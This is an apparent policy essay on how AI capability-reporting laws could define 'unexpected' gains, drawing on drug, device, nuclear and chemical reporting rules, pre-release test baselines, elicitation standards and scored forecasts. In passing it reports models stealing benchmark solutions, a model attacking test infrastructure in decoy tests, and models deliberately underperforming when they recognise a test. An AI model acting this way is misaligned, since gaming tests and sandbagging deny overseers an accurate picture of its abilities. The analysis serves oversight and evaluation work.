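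The sponsor writes the plan, which must analyse all the increased risks to the people in the trial. For a device that poses a significant risk, the trial cannot start until the FDA approves the application or 30 days pass without an objection. Most later changes to the plan also need approval, so a sponsor cannot simply add a complication once patients start to suffer from it. It can make minor changes to the risk analysis without approval and mention them in its annual report, but only if they do not affect patients' safety or the soundness of the study.

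The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports* requires an investigator to report an unanticipated effect to the sponsor and the trial's ethics committee within 10 working days of learning of it. A sponsor that evaluates the effect must send its results to the FDA within 10 working days of receiving notice. The FDA may therefore learn of an effect four weeks after the investigator does.

The definition also covers "any other unanticipated serious problem" that relates to the rights, safety or welfare of the people in the trial. Unlike the rest of the definition, this clause doesn't refer to a document, so someone has the difficult task of judging what people anticipated.

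### Nuclear plants

A nuclear plant has so many components that no list could include every combination of faults. The reporting rule therefore depends on whether an earlier analysis covered the plant's current condition. *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the operator to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within eight hours if the plant is in "an unanalyzed condition that significantly degrades plant safety". The baseline is in effect the plant's safety analysis, which the operator prepares and the NRC reviews, though the rule does not name it. A newer rule in the Code of Federal Regulations specifies which analysis counts by referring to a condition "not analyzed under § 53.450".

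The operator decides whether a condition qualifies. The NRC's 2024 *Event Report Guidelines* quote a 1983 statement that operators may use engineering judgment. According to the statement, a plant with two unrelated components out of service is technically in an unanalysed condition, but operators should report such a condition only if the components are functionally related or it significantly compromises safety. An older trigger had no such limit and covered any condition "outside the design basis of the plant". NRC staff recommended deleting it because it sometimes produced reports of events with little safety significance, and the current rule no longer contains it.

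One example in the guidelines resembles an AI model exceeding its forecast capabilities. Projections for one reactor were that 6 to 12 fuel rods would fail. Inspectors later found about 300 with holes through their metal casing, at least 25 times the forecast. The event was reportable under a companion criterion for seriously degraded plants because the failures exceeded anticipated values and were unique or widespread. The guidelines set no margin, so read literally, a thirteenth failed rod would also have exceeded the expected value.

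The eight hours start at discovery, which the guidelines define generously. If the operator cannot readily tell whether a condition is reportable, discovery occurs only when it finishes evaluating the condition. In another example, tests at a plant indicated 4 confirmed and 12 possible fuel leaks. Further tests found no additional failures, so the operator had nothing to report. The NRC adopted this definition because operators were likely to report such conditions early and then retract the reports. The disadvantage is that evaluations have no fixed time limit, as the guidelines say only that the time taken should be in keeping with the potential safety significance of the problem.

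Operators must also report a qualifying condition that has ended, if it occurred within three years before its discovery. During a reported event, they must immediately pass on "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". This is close to a duty to report a lack of understanding, but it applies only once something else has triggered a notification.

### Chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act uses a public list as one baseline and the regulator's own knowledge as another. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) keeps an inventory of chemical substances in American commerce, and a company must generally notify the agency at least 90 days before making a substance that is not on it. A company can usually tell whether a substance is listed without judging anyone's expectations. But the list shows only whether a substance is new, so this notice is required even for harmless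 new substances and is not triggered by the discovery of a danger in a listed one.

Section 8(e) of the act covers those discoveries. The EPA explains that anyone who makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical must report information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. The provision exempts only a company that actually knows the EPA "has been adequately informed" already. The company decides whether the exemption applies, but having expected the danger does not excuse it from reporting. The statute requires it to report immediately, and the agency's guidance allows 30 calendar days.

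A company is not excused from this duty if it misses dangers through negligence or deliberately avoids learning about them. The EPA says in its published questions and answers that the law does not require extraordinary efforts to find information, but that "known" information includes what a prudent person in the same position could reasonably be expected to know. A similar standard for model developers could cover an ability that outside researchers had already demonstrated in public.

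### Comparing an event with a document

| Rule | What fixes the expectation | Who writes it | Who decides that an event exceeds it | Time to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trials | Investigator brochure | Sponsor | Sponsor | 15 days, or 7 if fatal or life-threatening |
| Device trials | Investigational plan and application | Sponsor, with FDA approval for significant-risk devices | Investigator, then sponsor | 10 working days for each |
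| Nuclear plants | Safety analysis | Operator, with NRC review | Operator | 8 hours from discovery |
| Chemical inventory | List of existing substances | EPA | Company, by checking the list | 90 days before manufacture |
| Substantial-risk notices | What the EPA already knows | No single author | Company | 30 days, under guidance |

The first four rules define "unexpected" as "not in a document filed beforehand". A regulator can therefore check a company's decision later by comparing the event with the document as it stood on that date, without establishing what anyone believed. Under the drug and device rules, a serious effect is unexpected if the document does not mention it. By the same logic, if a test report on GPT-6 Astra did not mention writing network weights, that ability would be unexpected.

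A company could avoid reporting events by listing every conceivable one in the document that defines what is expected. When the FDA consulted on its rule, some commenters warned that sponsors might delay important reports by adding long lists of adverse events to their brochures. The FDA replied that such lists were inappropriate because they could obscure the risks that matter and so endanger patients. Its rule on predicted events offers firmer protection, because a sponsor cannot make an event expected just by predicting it. Doctors treating patients also need the brochure to be accurate, whereas a document that an AI developer wrote only for a regulator would have no such readers.

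### Too many reports

The drug rule has failed mainly by producing too many reports. In 2003 the FDA proposed that sponsors report a serious, unexpected event whenever they could not rule out the drug as its cause. Nearly all comments on this definition opposed it, many because nobody can completely rule out a cause. The 2010 rule therefore required positive evidence of a causal link, partly to reduce what the FDA called "noise".

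According to *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say* (Mezher, 2016), the FDA's cancer and blood disease office received an average of 17,686 expedited reports a year from 2006 to 2014, and the number rose slightly after the rule. A team led by FDA officials examined 160 randomly chosen reports from 2015 and found that 86% were uninformative or did not meet the criteria for submission. More than half (54%) concerned events already listed and therefore expected.

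Only 38 of the 160 reports met all three parts of the test. The team classed 16 of those as "anticipated", probably meaning that such patients often suffer these events whatever drug they take. The other 22 reports make up 14% of the sample, the share that the Pink Sheet's *Industry Needs To Submit Fewer Safety Reports, US FDA Official Says* describes as informative. In that article, the FDA's Jonathan Jarow, who helped lead the study, argues that sponsors "pull the fire alarm" too often.

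The sample was small, came from one office, is more than a decade old and excludes events that sponsors failed to report. Still, vague wording is unlikely to explain the 54%, because a sponsor can usually check whether its own brochure lists an event. The team's explanations included fear of liability, differences between countries' rules and unclear thresholds for analysing events in aggregate. A sponsor risks little by filing an unnecessary report but could lose a great deal in court if it omits a required one. AI developers would face the same incentive, so a clear baseline would not by itself prevent them from reporting every small improvement.

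The FDA has mostly responded with more guidance. It issued guidance in 2012, drafts in 2015 and 2021, and a final version for sponsors in December 2025. The final version includes new recommendations on aggregate analysis, which should let sponsors evaluate safety data with less need to reveal which patients received the drug (FDA, 2025). The guidance is meant to reduce over-reporting, according to *Sponsor responsibilities* (2025), a summary from RQA, a professional body for quality assurance. It is too recent to show whether it has worked. *Walking the tightrope of justifiable decision‑making*, a study from July 2026, still describes cautious reporting as a burden that can prevent academic trials from finishing on time, or at all.

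### Where the comparison with AI weakens

An investigator's brochure covers one drug, given to people for a known purpose, and describes its effects in an established medical vocabulary, so the list of possible effects is long but limited. A general-purpose model has no complete list of abilities, and its developer cannot test for abilities that nobody has thought of. If a law treated every unlisted ability as unexpected, a model would exceed its baseline whenever a user found it could write a new kind of poem.

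The drug rule avoids the equivalent problem by requiring that an event be serious. Doctors can apply this requirement because a death or a hospital admission is visible, and investigators are already watching their patients. An AI model's ability may go unnoticed until someone tests for it, and its seriousness depends on what people might later do with it. The closer medical precedent is therefore the duty to report worrying animal and laboratory findings, which also requires a judgment about harm that has not happened.

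An AI law could narrow the problem by naming a few dangerous fields, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and requiring developers to document what their models can do in each. Within those fields, a capability missing from the documentation could count as unexpected, as a side effect missing from the investigator's brochure does in a drug trial. The requirement to match specificity and severity would stop a developer from covering every future discovery with a phrase like "some cyber capability". But the list of fields would reflect its drafters' assumptions, so GPT-6 Astra's ability to write network weights would be reportable only if they had thought to include something like it.

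## Pre-release test results as the baseline

A developer's test results at release are the most direct record of what it expected from a model. Under a law that used them, the developer would test the model in each field listed in the law, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and record the score, the tasks and the elicitation methods. It would file this record with the regulator before release. If anyone later obtained a better result, the developer might have to report it, depending on the rest of the rule.

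Suppose a developer's record shows that its model wrote working exploits for 30 of 100 known software flaws. Four months later, a security company gets the same model to write working exploits for 55 of those 100. The regulator can compare the two numbers without asking what anyone at the developer believed, much as the FDA can check a side effect against an investigator brochure.

Pre-release test results are a suitable baseline for late discoveries and enhancements, because the model already has results to compare with later ones. They cannot identify an overshoot, because a new model's first tests create the baseline. A law could instead compare a new model's results with its predecessor's, but companies release new models largely because they are better, so nearly every release would count as unexpected.

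### Making two results comparable

The scores of 30 and 55 mean little without the conditions behind them. The filing has to fix at least six things:

- the tasks, and whether the model could have seen the answers during training
- the model version, including its safeguards, since a version that refuses most hacking requests will score badly whatever its ability
- the tools and scaffold
- the number of attempts at each task
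- the computing allowed per attempt, usually as a limit on tokens
- the scorer, which may be a program, a person or another model, and its definition of success.

A model's score can rise sharply just because it is allowed more attempts at each task. If a model has probability *p* of solving a task on one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. A model that succeeds 5% of the time on a single attempt has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and about a 92% chance in 50. If a developer filed the single-attempt figure as its baseline, a later test that allowed 50 attempts would appear to show an alarming gain even if the model had not changed.

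A drafter must also decide how closely later test conditions must match the filed ones. A law that counted only results obtained under identical conditions would miss most late discoveries, because people find hidden abilities by trying something new. But if the law accepted any conditions, a tester with a far larger budget could produce a "gain" without learning anything surprising about the model.

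One solution is to accept any later result as a candidate and then require the developer to find the source of the gain. The developer would run the filed version of the model with the new elicitation, and the current version with the old elicitation. If the filed version also scores 55 with the security company's scaffold, the scaffold explains the gain. If the current version scores 55 with the original scaffold, the model itself has changed. This works only if the developer can still run the filed version, so the law would also have to require developers to keep it in a runnable form.

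### What the EU Code requires developers to record

The closest existing equivalent to such a filing is in the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), in its chapter on safety and security. Working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake drafted the chapter. The Code is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act's duties for the most powerful models, although following it is not conclusive proof.

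A signatory to the Code must write a Model Report before it places a model on the market. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to the model's systemic risks and explain how the company ran the tests, which tasks it used, how it scored them and how it elicited the model's abilities. It must also compare scores across model versions and test settings, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, though the AI Office can ask for more. A careful description of elicitation would cover the number of attempts and the amount of computing used, but the Code does not require either figure.

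The Code also requires tests to be reproducible and to use state-of-the-art elicitation that will "minimise the risk of under-elicitation". Testers must at least match the elicitation abilities of people who might misuse the model, and the tools and scaffolds its users are likely to have. They need enough computing power and staff to find bugs and refusals that would artificially lower a score. They also need enough time, and the Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. Companies must include open-ended testing "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties".

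This is a demanding standard, and a regulator could build a baseline on it with three changes.

Using pre-release test results as the baseline would require a stricter reporting deadline. A company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may deliver its Model Report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim report at once. The interim report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable, but it need not contain the full test results. Users could therefore spend three weeks discovering what a model can do before the company files its record of what it expected.

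The record would also have to separate full evaluations from quick ones. Signatories run "lighter-touch" tests at intervals throughout a model's life, and these need not meet the standards for elicitation or rigour. A score from a quick automated check in March can't be fairly compared with one from a month of expert work in June.

The Code has no rule for comparing a later result with the filed one. A company must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". Such grounds include a development suggesting that the original assessment was materially inaccurate, which could cover a late discovery. But whether the duty applies depends on the company's argument for release. The jump from 30 to 55 would undermine an argument that the model could not write many exploits, but it might not undermine an argument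 that safeguards would stop criminals from using the model to write them. As models become more dangerous, companies have to rely more on safeguards, so unexpected capability gains become less likely to trigger the duty.

### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

Companies' own safety frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. A company applies the same thresholds to all its models, whereas a baseline is specific to one model. A model can therefore improve greatly without crossing a threshold, or cross one after a small, expected gain.

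The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on such targets from only a high-level goal. The High threshold is lower but no easier to measure, and the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls it "pretty vague".

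To apply these descriptions, OpenAI runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", which are scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group then judges all the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. The indicative scores would be useful in a legal filing because OpenAI sets them before it sees the results. But they do not bind even OpenAI, since the group can weigh other evidence against them.

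The framework also has something close to a trigger for unexpected gains, since it covers minor updates and smaller derived models that show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". OpenAI does not define "unexpectedly" or "significant", and such an increase leads to a round of testing, not a report to anyone. The provision is partly circular, because testing is the main way to discover these increases.

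Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned systems with access to sensitive assets, and one concerns automated research. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report with the evaluations and results for each model covered. These reports provide a record of results, but the tests can change from one report to the next.

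Anthropic's threshold for automated research is unusual because it depends partly on the company's own expectations. The threshold is met, for example, if AI progress reaches twice the rate the company would expect and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI, and automation is a plausible major cause. Anthropic revised the threshold in April and again in July 2026, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

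The frameworks also cover different fields:

| Field | Code of Practice (July 2025) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Named risk | Two thresholds | Two thresholds |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Named risk | Under research | No threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Named risk | Two thresholds | No threshold |
| Automated AI research | Part of loss of control | Two thresholds | One threshold |
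| Manipulation | Named risk | Excluded | No threshold |
| Loss of control | Named risk | Under research | One threshold, for misaligned systems |

If a law let each developer choose which fields to cover, the records would have large and inconsistent gaps. Legal lists do seem to influence what companies cover. OpenAI left persuasion out of its voluntary framework, but its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how its practices align with California's law and the EU Code, has risk tiers for harmful manipulation (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic also handles legal requirements in separate documents, so it may do cyber testing even though its voluntary policy has no cyber threshold.

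### How tests misstate ability

OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because scaffolds and techniques keep improving after the test. Claude Opus 5.5 often exhausted its output allowance on the Breakout test, so a developer that ran the test only once could easily have filed a baseline of zero for an ability the model had.

No known correction factor would turn a measured score into a true one. Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 tried something similar by calling for using 1% of computing on elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer between tested models and dangerous ones. The company dropped both figures in October 2024, saying that specific methods go out of date and that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine the right buffer size. The change also gave Anthropic more freedom, so its reasons deserve some suspicion,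 but nobody has since offered a figure that would clearly work better.

OpenAI's tests of Astra in the summer of 2026 are the best-documented recent example of problems with a capability score. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after a few days of testing, it could not rule out that the model had Critical ability in cybersecurity. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached Critical, and it released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

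Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can build exploits for known flaws. That score would be useless as a legal baseline, because the model could become much better at writing exploits and still score 100%. A law would need to treat a test with a perfect or near-perfect score as no longer measuring ability in that field, and require the developer to add harder tasks.

OpenAI built a replacement test, partly because it was worried about contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data. The new test used 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Scores on a new test normally can't be compared with scores on the old one, but OpenAI also ran the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the new test. Astra ran its own code on the target far more often than Sol did and used many fewer tokens. Rerunning an old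 model on a new test is probably the best way to keep a baseline usable after the original test stops being useful.

While taking this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. The test was meant to measure work on known flaws, so a record of only the score would have left out the more important finding. In a separate examination, experts saw the model discover unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and combine them into working attacks. The Code's requirement to submit any test runs that "materially inform the understanding of a systemic risk" would cover results like these, and a baseline filing needs an equivalent requirement.

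In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after the first warning, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described that update as yet to come. This indirectly suggests that Astra arrived earlier than OpenAI had planned for, although OpenAI did not describe the model's ability as a surprise.

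Tests can also overstate ability. If a model steals a solution and the scorer counts it as a success, or if the test is contaminated, the developer files a baseline that is too high for the skill under test. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built decoy tests from the hardest tasks in the benchmark whose answers its models had tried to get. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of the tests that simulated the benchmark environment, while Astra never did.

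Weak elicitation makes the baseline too low, so later reports will include apparent gains that only correct the baseline. Cheating and contamination make it too high, so a real gain can pass unnoticed. Missing a real gain is the worse error for a reporting rule designed to give warning. Models may also deliberately underperform when they recognise a test, so OpenAI's framework calls for either elicitation that overcomes this or a conservative upper bound on the results.

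### The incentive to test badly

If a reporting rule were the only rule, a developer would have some reason to test well, because thorough testing produces a high baseline, which makes embarrassing discoveries less likely later.

Capability thresholds create a stronger incentive in the other direction, toward weak testing, because a high score can lead to delays and extra safeguards. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. It also began monitoring all of the model's tool use, and estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work. Reporting to a regulator would be a small burden by comparison. A developer that tested weakly could postpone the safeguards, release the model and later report its capabilities as a surprise, perhaps even getting credit for openness.

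GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Stricter commitments like this give the public more protection if the company tests honestly, but they also give the company more to gain from a low score. This incentive does not always determine what a company reports. OpenAI published its finding about Astra before it was certain, even though doing so considerably harmed its own interests.

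A badly drafted rule would most favor a developer that did no testing, because it would have no score to trigger safeguards and no baseline for a later result to exceed. In a field where scores have no other consequences, developers would be tempted to inflate the baseline, since a reported score of 90 out of 100 leaves little room for a later gain. The law therefore needs to guard against scores that are too high as well as too low.

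### Minimum standards and outside testers

A minimum standard for elicitation is the obvious remedy for weak tests. It can set fixed numbers, such as a computing budget and a number of attempts, or a general requirement, such as the Code's "state of the art". Fixed numbers are easy to check, but Anthropic's lasted only thirteen months. A general requirement stays current, but to penalise a weak test, a regulator would have to prove what the best available methods were when the company ran it.

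A law could combine the two by having the regulator set minimum numbers, which it could revise, and requiring developers to use the strongest settings, tools and scaffolds that they offer to customers or use in their own published results. This second requirement would be unusually easy to enforce because the regulator could check, for example, whether a company had advertised a higher cyber score than it had filed.

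Outside testers would help with scores that are too low or too high, because they gain nothing from either. The Code requires independent evaluators in addition to the company's own team, and the company must give them adequate time, computing and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. OpenAI's framework is weaker, because the company works with outside testers if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing and if such testing is "available and feasible". Anthropic requires outside review of its Risk Reports in some circumstances, but the reviewers assess the company's evidence and reasoning and do not have to test the model again. They might notice a badly designed test, but they would be less likely to find an ability that the company had missed.

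The Code's requirement for outside testing has two exceptions that a stricter law should narrow. One lets a company proceed without outside testers if it looked for qualified ones early and found none, for example after a public call open for 20 business days. The company then only has to take the extra uncertainty into account. If its test record is to serve as a baseline, it would be better to treat that record as provisional until an independent party has tested the model.

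The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. To qualify, the model must score no higher than the older one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible error and minor increases that add no material risk. The company runs these benchmarks itself, so if it tests the new model poorly, the model could be exempted from the outside tests that would reveal the poor testing. The Code limits this danger by applying its general evaluation requirements to the benchmarks and by requiring that no other known difference between the models raise the risk. Even so, occasional outside checks of models for which companies claim the exception would be an inexpensive safeguard.

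Outside testing also has to continue after release, because some capabilities are discovered only then. The Code requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released versions. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. Under a baseline law, these evaluators could supply the later results that the regulator compares with the filed record.

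### Treating an untested field as zero

To stop developers from benefiting by not testing, a law could set the baseline at zero in any field it names that a developer left untested. Any ability that someone later demonstrated in that field would then exceed that baseline, so not testing would be riskier for the developer than testing.

A literal baseline of zero would produce a large number of trivial reports. If a developer had not tested its model on radiological weapons, a user who got it to summarise an encyclopedia article on radiation would have shown more than zero ability. The law should define zero as no help beyond what people can already get without the model. The FRONTIER Act's exclusion of publicly available assistance offers suitable wording. OpenAI applies the same idea with a fixed date, comparing the help a model gives with biological weapons to the tools available in 2021.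 A fixed date is useful because each new model would otherwise add to what counts as publicly available help.

A developer could try to avoid a baseline of zero by running a token test, such as a five-question quiz, and filing the result. The law can prevent this by treating any test below the minimum standard as if it had not been run. The same rule would suit tests on which the model scored nearly perfectly or had probably seen the answers, since neither kind shows what the model can do.

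This remedy would burden small developers most, because they are least able to pay for specialist testing in every field. Under the Code, they can seek support from the AI Office, and a national law could provide free standard tests that satisfy the minimum. The burden would also shrink over time. Once a developer has reported an ability in an untested field, that result can replace zero as the baseline, so the developer would not have to report the same ability again.

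## The developer's own predictions as the baseline

Unlike pre-release tests, a forecast can be filed before the model exists, so it can reveal an overshoot. Under a forecast rule, the law would name the capabilities and the tests, and the developer would file a predicted range for each score before training the model. Any score above its range would be unexpected by definition.

For example, a developer might file a 90% range of 40 to 60 for a test with 100 known software flaws, meaning it sees a 90% chance that the finished model will write working exploits for 40 to 60 of them. If the model succeeds on 70, the developer has to report the result.

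The filing date matters because developers test models during training. A forecast filed shortly before release could simply copy results that the developer already had. Before training starts, the developer knows its planned computing power and data but has no results to copy. (A formula can also turn those inputs into a forecast without the developer's judgment, but that is a different baseline.)

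A forecast could also cover late discoveries and enhancements if the developer had to predict the best score anyone would get with the model in its first year on the market. The predicted range would be wider, because the score would depend on customers' ingenuity as well as on the model.

An AI law can't copy the FDA's rule that a side effect counts as expected only if it has already been observed, because developers can't observe a model that doesn't exist yet. If the law accepts predictions instead, it needs another way to stop developers from predicting every possible capability gain so that none counts as unexpected.

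### What the EU Code requires

The main legal precedent is Measure 1.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Signatories divide systemic risks into tiers, which work like the capability thresholds in company frameworks. For each risk with tiers, a signatory's safety framework must estimate when the company can "reasonably foresee" having a model in a higher tier than any of its current models has reached. The estimates can be time ranges or probability distributions, and they can draw on surveys and forecasts produced with other companies. The signatory must justify its estimates and state the assumptions and uncertainties behind them.

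METR (2025) published a sample framework with a blank form for a company's forecasts. For each risk, the company enters the probability that it will exceed its current highest tier within a certain number of months, and the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of its forecast for when that will happen. If a company entered 4, 12 and 30 months for cyberattacks and had a model that exceeded the tier after 2 months, it would have given at most a 10% chance to that happening so soon. A regulator could treat that as an overshoot without any further definition.

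The Code sets no direct consequence for a wrong estimate. A signatory must reassess its framework if it has reasonable grounds to believe the framework is no longer adequate, for example because a model has developed "materially changed capabilities". It must then update the framework if necessary and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. The AI Office might eventually learn this way that a capability arrived earlier than estimated, but the five days start only when the signatory confirms the update, and the signatory does not have to disclose in it that the old estimate was wrong.

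The Code's deadlines are also too loose for a baseline. A company must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. By then it may have finished most of its testing, and it can update the framework later. But the Code requires a changelog with dates and version numbers, so a regulator could at least find out which estimate was in force when a result came in.

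Tiers are also as coarse as the capability thresholds they resemble, and their boundaries often depend on judgment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks of five leading developers sometimes lack quantitative thresholds. If a tier is defined only in words, the company can dispute when its model reached it. OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule out that it has. This is prudent for safety, but the date of a crossing then depends partly on how cautious the company is.

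OpenAI's framework also shows how the requirement can stop working once a model reaches the top tier. Its highest cyber tier, Tier 3, is worded almost identically to the Critical threshold, and OpenAI concluded in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached that threshold. If Astra is in Tier 3, OpenAI has no higher cyber tier left to forecast. A rule based on test scores would avoid this problem as long as someone kept adding harder tests.

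The published version of OpenAI's framework, from May 2026, describes the tiers but contains no estimates of when OpenAI's models will reach them, so outsiders cannot compare the company's forecasts with what happened. OpenAI may still have complied with Measure 1.1, because the published version is a summary and the AI Office is entitled to the unredacted framework.

The companies that signed the Code discuss it with the AI Office in a Signatory Taskforce, whose third meeting, in March 2026, covered forecasting. Participants considered combining different companies' estimates into an industry view that they could update regularly, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. Research organisations also presented approaches to forecasting. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*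 (2026) describes the July meeting's discussion of monitoring after release, competition between developers and copyright, but does not mention forecasts.

A forecast pooled across the industry would be a poor baseline for any one developer. The leading company would exceed it with almost every model, including models that performed exactly as planned, while a company in fifth place could far exceed its own predictions without ever exceeding the pooled forecast. Pooling would keep each company's plans hidden, and no single company could change the forecast much, but it is more useful as a check on individual filings than as a replacement for them.

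### Rewarding an honest range

If a forecast's only consequence is that the developer must report results above it, the developer has an incentive to file a range of 0 to 100 for every test so that it never has to report anything.

Statisticians have a standard remedy, called the interval score, which grades a range once the result is known. For a range from *l* to *u* and a result *x*, the score is:

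- *S* = (*u* − *l*) if *x* falls within the range
- *S* = (*u* − *l*) + (2/*a*)(*l* − *x*) if *x* is below *l*
- *S* = (*u* − *l*) + (2/*a*)(*x* − *u*) if *x* is above *u*.

Lower scores are better. The letter *a* is the share of results that should fall outside the range. For a 90% range, *a* is 0.1 and 2/*a* is 20, so the developer's score is the width of the range in points, plus 20 for each point by which the result misses the range.

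Suppose firm A files a range of 40 to 60 for each of ten tests and firm B files 10 to 95. Nine of the results fall between 40 and 60, and the tenth is 70. Firm A scores 20 on each of the nine and 20 + 20 × 10 = 220 on the tenth, for an average of 40. Firm B's range contains every result, but its width gives firm B a score of 85 on each test. Firm A would still beat firm B if it missed by ten points on three of the ten tests, or if it missed only once and that result were as high as 92.

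Under this formula, a developer that cares only about its score does best by predicting honestly. Raising the top of the range by one point always worsens the score by one point, but improves it by 20 points if the result is above the new top. This is worthwhile only if the developer thinks the chance of such a result is more than 1 in 20. The best top is therefore the value that the developer thinks the result has a 5% chance of exceeding. By the same reasoning, the best bottom is the value that the developer thinks the result has a 5% chance of falling below, which leaves a 90% chance that the result is within the range.

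Developers will care about more than their scores. In the example, firm B's wide ranges worsen its score by 45 points per test, or 450 over ten tests, and spare it one report. If avoiding a report is worth more to a company than 450 points, it will still file wide ranges. A regulator can respond by attaching heavier consequences to bad scores, perhaps through more frequent audits, or by making reports less damaging to the companies that file them. The second option is probably better, since a company that expects a report to bring bad publicity and halt its release will accept heavy penalties to avoid one.

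### Limiting the width

A law could also limit the width of a range directly, for example to 30 points on a 100-point test. This would rule out firm B's filing before any results came in.

A cap alone would not be enough, because a developer could file a narrow range that is far too high. Firm C in the table below files 75 to 95, a range as narrow as firm A's, and never has to report anything. Its score is very poor, however, because the formula penalises results below the range as heavily as results above it. For simplicity, the table assumes that the nine ordinary results are all 50.

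| Firm | Range filed | Score for a result of 50 | Score for a result of 70 | Average over ten tests | Reports due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 to 60 | 20 | 220 | 40 | 1 |
| B | 10 to 95 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 0 |
| C | 75 to 95 | 520 | 120 | 480 | 0 |

A drafter should keep the penalty for results below the predicted range. Low results have no warning value, but without that penalty nothing in the formula would stop a developer from moving its whole range upward.

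The lower penalty still gives developers an incentive to skew their tests, though a smaller one. A developer that forecast too high could reduce its penalty by testing until it got a good score, which would be harmless, but one that forecast too low could test weakly to stay within its range. The result that the regulator compares with the forecast must therefore meet the same minimum elicitation standards as a filed test record.

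The main drawback of a cap is that a developer using a new training method may have no idea whether its model will score 20 or 80, and forcing it to choose a 30-point range would make its forecast falsely precise. The law could let the developer file a wider range if it explains why, and use the previous model's score as the baseline for that test. This would probably lead to more reports on the least predictable models, where regulators need them most.

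### How many forecasts a regulator needs

A single result is very weak evidence of how well a developer forecasts. Even an honest developer should expect about one result in ten to fall outside its 90% ranges, and a developer can look accurate just by setting very wide ranges.

Ten results are not enough either. If the results are independent, an honest developer has about a 35% chance of seeing all ten fall within its ranges, so a clean record doesn't show that a developer padded its ranges. An honest developer also has a 7% chance of three or more misses, which would look like carelessness. Fifty results are much more informative, because an honest developer would see all 50 fall within its ranges only about once in 200 times. A regulator could reasonably ask a developer with that record to explain it.

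A regulator would need several years of filings to judge a developer's honesty, even though the developer could reach 50 forecasts fairly quickly. If a law named four fields with three tests each, a developer that released four models a year would file twelve forecasts per model, or 48 a year. These forecasts would not be independent. An improvement in training that makes a model better at writing exploits may also make it better at planning laboratory work, and then all twelve forecasts for that model would be wrong because of the same surprise.

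Contests between experienced forecasters suggest that scoring can detect large differences in performance but not small ones. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters from the prediction platform Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from chance. In the second quarter of 2025, when they led by about 20 points, the difference was statistically significant. A regulator should likewise be able to identify a developer that pads its ranges excessively, but not to rank two developers that are both trying to predict accurately.

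### How good predictions have been

Most forecasters underestimated AI progress over the last year and a half. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with actual results over that period. The general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also expected slower progress than occurred. Todd's own March 2025 forecasts for the end of 2026 were also too low.

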